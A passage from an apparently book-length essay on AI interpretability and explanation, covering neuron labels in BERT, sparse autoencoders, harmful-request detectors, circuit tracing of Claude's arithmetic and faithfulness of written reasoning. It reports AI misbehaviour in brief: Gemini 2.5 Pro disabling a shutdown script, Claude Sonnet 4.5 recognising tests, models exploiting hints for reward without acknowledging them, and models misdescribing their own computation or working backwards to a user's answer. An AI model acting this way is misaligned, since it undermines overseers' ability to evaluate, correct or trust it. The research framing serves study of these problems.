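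The main result would be how often each group followed right advice and wrong advice. If the third group rejected more wrong advice than the second, without rejecting more right advice, the clinical text would have improved its judgement. If the third group followed more of both kinds of advice, the text would have made it more compliant. If the fifth group did as well as the third, the hospital could give its doctors the medical information without the model.

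Asking clinicians for a first estimate would show who changed their mind, but could also alter the result. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped diagnosis much more when doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses. Half of each group could therefore skip the first estimate. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* adds useful realism by having physicians question a simulated patient aloud. The researchers measured accuracy and agreement with wrong suggestions because they expected AI help to increase both.

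Researchers often ask people to predict a model's output from its explanation, but this easier test would not be an adequate substitute for experiments with clinicians. Liao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that it does not capture whether people know when the model is likely to be wrong, and suggest asking directly whether a given prediction is uncertain. In their review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, including Clancey of the MYCIN project, call for researchers to report their control conditions fully and to evaluate the person and the machine working together.

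The trial would need about 350 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 per cent in the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow. If each clinician saw four wrong predictions, each group would need about 90 clinicians, and probably more, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the 23 radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning saw four wrong diagnoses each, or 92 in all.

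## Language-model components whose meaning depends on the text tested

The heat maps in the pneumonia experiment marked a region of an X-ray, and the clinician had to work out what the model had detected there. With language models, researchers often try to provide that description by labeling the model's internal parts. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Each position in a list is a *neuron*, and its value for a given text is its *activation*. To label a neuron, researchers usually run many texts through the model, collect the ones that activate it most strongly and describe what they have in common. If the top texts are all about football, they label it a football neuron.

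The label researchers give a component depends on which texts they run through the model. People who later use the model may write about quite different things, and the label may not hold for their texts.

### One neuron, three descriptions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this in BERT, the small language model later used to select guideline passages for the diabetes dashboard. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded the 768 numbers in its final layer for each. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages collected for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

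On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song means, such as one by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described somebody pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had looked only at Quora could reasonably have called this a neuron for song titles.

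To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both found one in 80 per cent of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 14 per cent of the 29 random sets. The annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of 33 sets from random *directions*, which are randomly weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers. A random mixture is unlikely to represent a concept that BERT uses, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is weak evidence that a neuron detects it. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

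BERT gives sentences on the same subject similar numbers, and the four collections occupy largely separate regions of its numerical space. The top sentences in any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a theme, which changes from one collection to the next. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in Italy are Alpine and mostly German-speaking, while the ten northernmost in Australia are tropical, because neighbouring towns resemble one another and the two countries are in different places. "North" still means neither Alpine nor tropical. Bolukbasi and colleagues also attribute the patterns partly to the annotators' imagination, since one annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

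Some neurons did have a steadier relation to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. BERT evidently has some directions with a general meaning, but a list of top-activating sentences is a poor way to find them.

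### Sparse autoencoders

BERT is now mainly of historical interest, and many researchers have turned from single neurons to *features* that a second program learns from the model's activity. (These are directions inside the model, unlike the inputs in a feature attribution.) The second program is usually a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which rewrites the activity as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set. A common version solves

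$$\min_{\phi,\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert a-\psi(\phi(a))\rVert^2\bigr]+\lambda\,\lVert\phi(a)\rVert_1.$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations in one layer. The encoder $\phi$ gives each feature a strength, and most of these strengths are zero. The decoder $\psi$ multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to reconstruct $a$. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the strengths, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that sum.

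In an invented example with $\lambda = 0.1$, one solution uses three features with strengths of 2, 1 and 1 and has an error of 0.5, for a total of 0.9. Another uses forty features whose strengths add up to 12 and has an error of 0.1, for a total of 1.3. Training selects for the first, which is less accurate but easier to inspect.

The formula doesn't require a feature to mean anything. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that very different sets of features can achieve similar totals. The training text also limits what an SAE can separate. If sentiment and topic always change together in that text, the features need not represent either one separately.

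In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. In the conference version, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real models, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct most of its data from mostly wrong features, so good reconstruction does not prove that the features are right.

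Methods for naming features have improved since 2021. Typically, a language model reads texts that activate a feature strongly, weakly and not at all, and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts, and researchers score the description by how well the predictions match the actual activations. Unlike a list of the sentences that activate the feature most, this method tests the description, but the score applies only to the kind of text tested.

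A description may also be too general to identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) analysed a published set of human-written labels for SAE features and found that 82.1 per cent of the features shared their label with at least one other feature, and 40.3 per cent with at least nine others. Someone who knew only the label would, on average, still have to choose among the equivalent of about seven equally likely features. If two features with the same label behave differently on medical notes, a hospital cannot tell from the label which one it has.

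### Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAE features on the practical task of detecting when a user of a language model intends harm. They compared the features with a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. The probe learned its weights from examples that people had labelled harmful or harmless. The SAE detectors learned from the same examples, but could use only one or a few features.

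The team expected the SAE detectors to work better than probes on unfamiliar requests. A probe has many weights and could pick up accidental patterns in the training examples, while a few meaningful SAE features should capture what makes a request harmful.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 requests. Some harmful requests included a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but asked only for an innocent task, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 requests from other collections, with different jailbreaks and innocent tasks, such as finding synonyms.

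The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features matched the probe on familiar requests but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

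The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity. It scored about 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activity when tested on familiar requests, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had lost some information about harmful intent, and testing only on familiar requests would hardly have revealed the loss.

This is good evidence against using these features for this detector, but the reason for the result is unclear. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, especially since it depends partly on the labellers' values. The SAE may have missed the concepts that matter, or represented accidental patterns just as well as important ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these explanations, only some of which would mean the features' descriptions were wrong.

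Other tasks have given similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE detectors with ordinary methods on many data sets and found that the SAE detectors did worse on average. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising SAE results kept disappearing once they found a strong method for comparison.

Despite this result, SAEs may still be useful for finding problems nobody has thought of. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Smith and colleagues examined the SAE features that best separated their harmful and harmless examples, and found one that appeared to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team corrected this and other differences in format before training the final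 detectors, so the probe's excellent score may be partly due to the SAE. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws without an SAE, for instance by reading the texts that most activated a linear probe.

The result also does not mean that linear probes are reliable on every kind of unfamiliar data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested new combinations of known concepts. In one design, the training data paired the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Both linear probes and SAEs failed on such combinations. The unfamiliar requests in the Google DeepMind test differed from the training examples, but apparently not in a way that made the probe fail.

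### Usefulness or understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after these tests. In late 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers should judge their work by concrete tasks and try simple methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well a sparse set of features reconstructed a model's activity. In hindsight, it could not say what more accurate reconstruction would allow anyone to do.

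Its best example comes from Anthropic's tests of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, mostly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction related to this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAE features did no better than this much simpler method. The researchers consider it possible but unlikely that the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, which would have caused the rise by itself.

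In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it had prioritised finishing its maths problems over allowing the shutdown. When the prompt clearly stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team found and tested this explanation without needing to look inside the model.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, makes the opposing case. It argues that behaviour alone may not show which of two explanations is right, for example when a model may be scheming. It also argues that someone who understands why a method works is more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

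The essay's main evidence is progress on *circuits*, the sets of connected parts that carry out a particular behaviour. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (parts that move information between words), each with 64 channels. The essay reports that its author's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team tested each circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values taken from all the kinds of text used in training, which is a stricter test than using averages from only text about the task. These circuits are in small models that the team trained to be easy to interpret, so the method has yet to be shown to work on models people already use.

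Circuit tracing, which Anthropic developed, is less rigorous but works on much larger models. The next section includes a trace of how one such model adds two numbers. The Google DeepMind team itself credits this kind of work with discovering that models plan ahead without stating the plan in their output, which nobody would have thought to set as a task beforehand. An undated Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds cases in which understanding a model helped people build better ones, such as Zeiler and Fergus's use of a new attribution method in 2013 to develop an image classifier that was the best of its time. These are good examples of unforeseen benefits, but they don't show how often such research produces nothing useful.

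Joshi and colleagues object to the task-based view. They argue that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. The failures on new combinations of concepts are an example. This objection is serious against relying on a single benchmark, but weaker against the Google DeepMind proposal, which includes the same warning. The example given there is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss real deception. Under the proposal, making a successful prediction from an explanation also counts as a task, so understanding isn't excluded.

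The 2026 results complicate both positions. Success on familiar tasks may not carry over to new combinations, but the artificial-data test and the duplicated labels suggest that SAE features do not yet provide the understanding that would help. A test on the intended task is better evidence than a named feature for someone deciding whether to use a detector now. The argument for studying mechanisms is stronger, though still based more on hope than on results, when nobody can test the question in advance, such as how a future model will behave when it is unsupervised.

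One reader of the ambitious essay argued that complete understanding is impossible, because being certain of any answer would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it false. Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether there might be a correct explanation for each kind of text but no single one for all of them. If so, neuron 221 would have several correct descriptions, and the mistake would be to apply one to text it doesn't cover.

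### Testing a description where it will be used

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several data sets. More variety helps, but a hospital mainly needs to know whether an interpretation holds for its own records. Suppose its language model summarises ward notes, and researchers have used web pages to label one of the model's features "chest pain". In this invented example, nurses read 400 ward notes and find that 100 report chest pain. The feature is active in 60 of these, and in 90 of the other 300. It therefore misses 40 per cent of the notes that report chest pain, and 60 per cent of the notes that activate it do not report chest pain.

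A nurse could probably see why, because many notes say that a patient "denies chest pain", and others abbreviate chest pain to "CP", which can also stand for cerebral palsy. Neither usage is likely to be common on the web pages. The nurse can correct the feature's description and suggest which notes to test next, although this does not make the feature itself more accurate.

Even an accurate description of a feature does not show that the model uses it. The researchers should change the feature's strength while the model summarises ward notes, and see whether mentions of chest pain appear or disappear. They should compare this with an equally large change in a random direction, since disturbing a model in any way may alter what it writes. If removing the feature has little effect, the model may still normally use it, because other parts of the model can compensate for its loss.

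Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to distinguish what such tests can establish:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activity | The layer contains information about refusal | The model uses that information to refuse |
| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusals on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it works for new jailbreaks |
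| For one prompt, a particular change would have caused a refusal | The claim about that prompt | The same change would work for other prompts |

They also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That share depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so it is better evidence of unclear wording than of wrong results.

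Researchers disagree about how to interpret interventions. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that some methods for changing a chosen direction can themselves create an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested the method. Either way, researchers should repeat an intervention on notes they did not use to find the direction.

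Researchers should then state which texts the description covers. For the chest pain feature, it could read: "In 400 English ward notes from this hospital, this feature was active in 60 of the 100 that reported chest pain and in 90 of the others, including many that denied it." This is less convenient than "chest pain", but a physician who reads it will know not to rely on the feature to find every patient with chest pain. If the hospital starts using a new template for its notes, the researchers will have to repeat the test.

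## Language models that give a textbook account of their own answers

Researchers who label a model's internal parts have to work out what each part does, and it would be much easier to ask the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. Asked to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, it gave 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens to make 9. This method is correct and many schools teach it, but a trace of the computation showed that the model had reached its answer differently.

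### Two paths to 95

In circuit tracing, a second program learns features that stand in for the model's neurons, 30 million of them in this case. Researchers then map how the active features influence one another for one particular text. To see what the arithmetic features respond to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the map showed two paths running in parallel:

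- A rough path combined "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" and produced "a sum near 92".
- A last-digit path combined "a number ending in 6" with "a number ending in 9" and produced "a sum ending in 5", much as a person recalls an entry in a memorised addition table.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer. The rough path already covers the tens, so the model doesn't need to carry.

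The model's reply was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the trace shows no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens. The researchers first traced the sum on its own, then traced the 95 in the conversation itself and found the same features.

A trace is a hypothesis about the model, so Anthropic's researchers tested it by changing features in the original model and checking its answers. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. This does not rule out carrying, because a pupil who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the ones place would have given 92.

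Suppressing the table entry for 6 plus 9 was more informative. The model's answers then spread over a range of about five numbers. Someone adding in columns who lost the sum of the ones would have no idea of the last digit, but a path that roughly estimates the sum would still narrow the answer to a few numbers. The model also uses this table entry outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry helps it predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. Swapping in the entry for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

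The method has serious limits. The features only approximate the original model, and the map fills the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. The map also takes as given how the model moves information between words. The model could therefore be carrying a 1 in a part of the computation that the researchers could not see. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Anthropic's researchers also mislabelled some arithmetic features when they had only example texts to go by, and found the mistakes by checking every possible sum. Nobody can check features for medicine or law that completely.

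Studies of other models support the general picture. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by turning along the helix, as a clock hand starting at 8 reaches 1 after five hours. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also works on circular representations.

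Carrying may be a good description of how a different system adds. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a very small network for five-digit addition that got sums wrong when a 1 had to carry through four digits, as in 77778 + 22222.

### A lesson or a report

A pupil who asks how to get 95 needs a method she can use again. She can use the method in the model's reply to add 47 and 28. She adds the ones to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds the tens and the carried 1 to get 7. The traced method would be hard to teach her, because she would first need to be able to reliably estimate the sum of 36 and a number near 60. The reply is a good explanation for her whether or not the model follows it.

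An engineer who wants to know where the model's sums will go wrong is asking how the model itself adds. If she believes the textbook reply, she will mainly test sums that need carrying. On the two-path account, the model could be out by ten in any sum where the rough path's estimate is too far off. If that path had produced 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, not 95. This prediction comes from a simplified picture of the mechanism and would need testing, but an engineer who relied on the textbook reply would have no reason to test it.

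In van Fraassen's terms, the topic of the pupil's question is that 36 and 59 make 95, and the topic of the engineer's is that this model printed 95. Unlike Claude, MYCIN could print the rule it had used, but it could not give the medical reason for the rule. Claude gave a sound reason for the answer but presented it as a computation it had probably not done.

### Why the reply reads like a textbook

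Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Because it learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, nothing required its explanations to match its method.

Sarkar (2024) argues more generally, in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, that a language model explains an earlier answer by running again and predicting one word after another to suit the request. A report on how the answer came about would have to draw on facts about the model's weights, activity or training data, and the model cannot report those facts if it has no access to them while it writes. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single request does not change this. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside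 the process they seem to describe. He avoids "rationalisation" because it would suggest that the model had at least introspected.

He gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had treated a second output as a check on the first. He asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was and that he could find it in legal databases.

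Sarkar's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports, because a model continuing a text can use information it stored while processing earlier words. Lindsey and colleagues also found circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track whether the model can answer a question. A model could therefore describe some of its own processing correctly. But Sarkar's argument does show that a reader has no reason to assume a model's description is correct without testing it.

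### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sarkar's argument applies less directly here, because the model can use what it has written, so the reasoning may help produce the answer. But the reasoning can still mislead. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. The trace showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the written steps consistently led to the new one. When the task needed only the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever the user suggested.

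Tracing one prompt at a time is slow, so most researchers plant hints instead. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards a particular answer, such as the user's opinion or a clue in the metadata. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a test that Anthropic published in 2025, which used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so longer reasoning is not a sign of fuller disclosure. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

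Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. These models date from early 2026 or before, and the figures may not apply to the closed models that many people use.

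The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that the same DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young cites another study in which R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The scoring method also affects the rates. Three automatic methods applied to Young's 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

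By a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts contained acknowledgements of the hint, compared with only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. This doesn't establish Young's suggestion that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. Reasoning that contains a keyword may mention the hint without admitting that it changed the answer, and a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The gap still matters to users who see only the final answer.

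Written reasoning can be useful even if it is often incomplete. It helped Google DeepMind's researchers work out why Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a shutdown script. Researchers can test an influence that the reasoning mentions, but they learn very little if it doesn't mention one.

### Leaving things out without misstating them

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise between a textbook explanation and an account of the system's computation. Their approach, Explanatory AI, would have systems answer "Why does this make sense?" in terms of the user's field. The answer may leave out much of the computation, but Meske and colleagues accept only "reduced completeness rather than reduced correctness".

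An explanation must therefore be faithful to what it is supposed to describe. If it accompanies a prediction, the factors it presents as decisive must have been decisive for the model that made the prediction. If it only teaches the subject, it must match its sources. It may omit secondary factors. It may also simplify, provided that it preserves what matters for the decision and the reader is warned that it is approximate. Swartout's "white lies" about the digitalis dose would have to meet these conditions. An explanation must never give a reason that the model or source does not support, and it must omit less when the decision is more serious.

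By this rule, Claude's reply fails because of the word "I". "Add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens" correctly describes how to do the addition, but "I added the ones" makes the reply a claim about the model, and the trace contradicts the rest of that claim.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, true statements can mislead by omission, as when a carmaker blames a poor road and leaves out the late braking. Meske and colleagues respond that domain experts and the organisation using the system should decide which factors it must always mention, which is sensible but leaves the difficult choice to them. Second, the rule is unclear about language models that explain their own answers. Meske and colleagues require an explanation to be faithful to the model that made the decision, but not to the internal computation of the model that writes the explanation. When Claude adds two numbers and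 then explains the sum, the same model does both. I think the rule has to cover the computation in that case, since otherwise it would permit the reply that misleads the engineer.

Meske and colleagues' evidence that people want such explanations comes from six home-care nurses in Germany and six AI experts. The nurses never asked how an algorithm worked, which is good evidence about what they want during a shift, but they were not trying to detect a faulty recommendation. The researchers also drew mock-ups of possible systems but did not test them on users.

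### Labelling each sentence

A system could apply the rule by showing where each sentence comes from. In the imagined kidney alert, the model had no input for drugs, and the estimate rose because a urine measurement was missing. The physician's screen might show the following sentences.

| Sentence | Label | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded urine output added 15 points to the estimate. | Risk model | The feature attribution and its settings |
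| The model does not use information about drugs. | Risk model | The list of inputs |
| Nobody has measured her urine since six this morning. | Patient record | The ward chart |
| Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. | Medical source | The cited passage |
| The estimate rose because she takes ibuprofen. | None; the software withholds it | No source supports it |

The sentence about the model's inputs is necessary because a physician who reads about ibuprofen next to a high estimate may otherwise assume that the two are connected. Each label also has to apply to a single sentence, not to a whole answer as in the early version of the diabetes dashboard.

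The software should label each sentence according to where it came from, for example a fixed template filled in with the attribution or a retrieved passage. If a language model then rewrites the text, a person or another program has to compare the result with the sources. If the language model labeled its own sentences, those labels would need checking too.

An explanation of Claude's sum could describe the method of carrying under "How to add on paper", but "How the model got 95" would have to be marked "unknown" unless somebody had traced the computation. Sarkar similarly recommends that the system state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

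No experiment seems to have directly tested whether readers notice such labels or draw different conclusions because of them, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Sarkar cites studies in which guiding questions improved reading comprehension and explanations phrased as questions helped people spot faulty logic. These studies suggest that small changes in presentation can make readers think. But Meske and colleagues cite research in which people read more into easily understood explanations than was there and remained overconfident about it. In another study they cite, numbers helped people identify errors, but combining numbers with verbal explanations, as the labelled screen does, increased blind trust. Meske and colleagues also noted that care staff often stop reading long texts after the first sentence, so a label at the end of a paragraph would probably go unread.

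An experiment could show physicians the first four sentences of the table with correct labels, shuffled labels or no labels, and then ask what would happen to the estimate if someone deleted ibuprofen from the patient's record. The correct answer is that the estimate would not change. Half the physicians in each group should see a version without the sentence about the model's inputs, because that sentence reveals the answer and might be enough for physicians to answer correctly without help from the labels.
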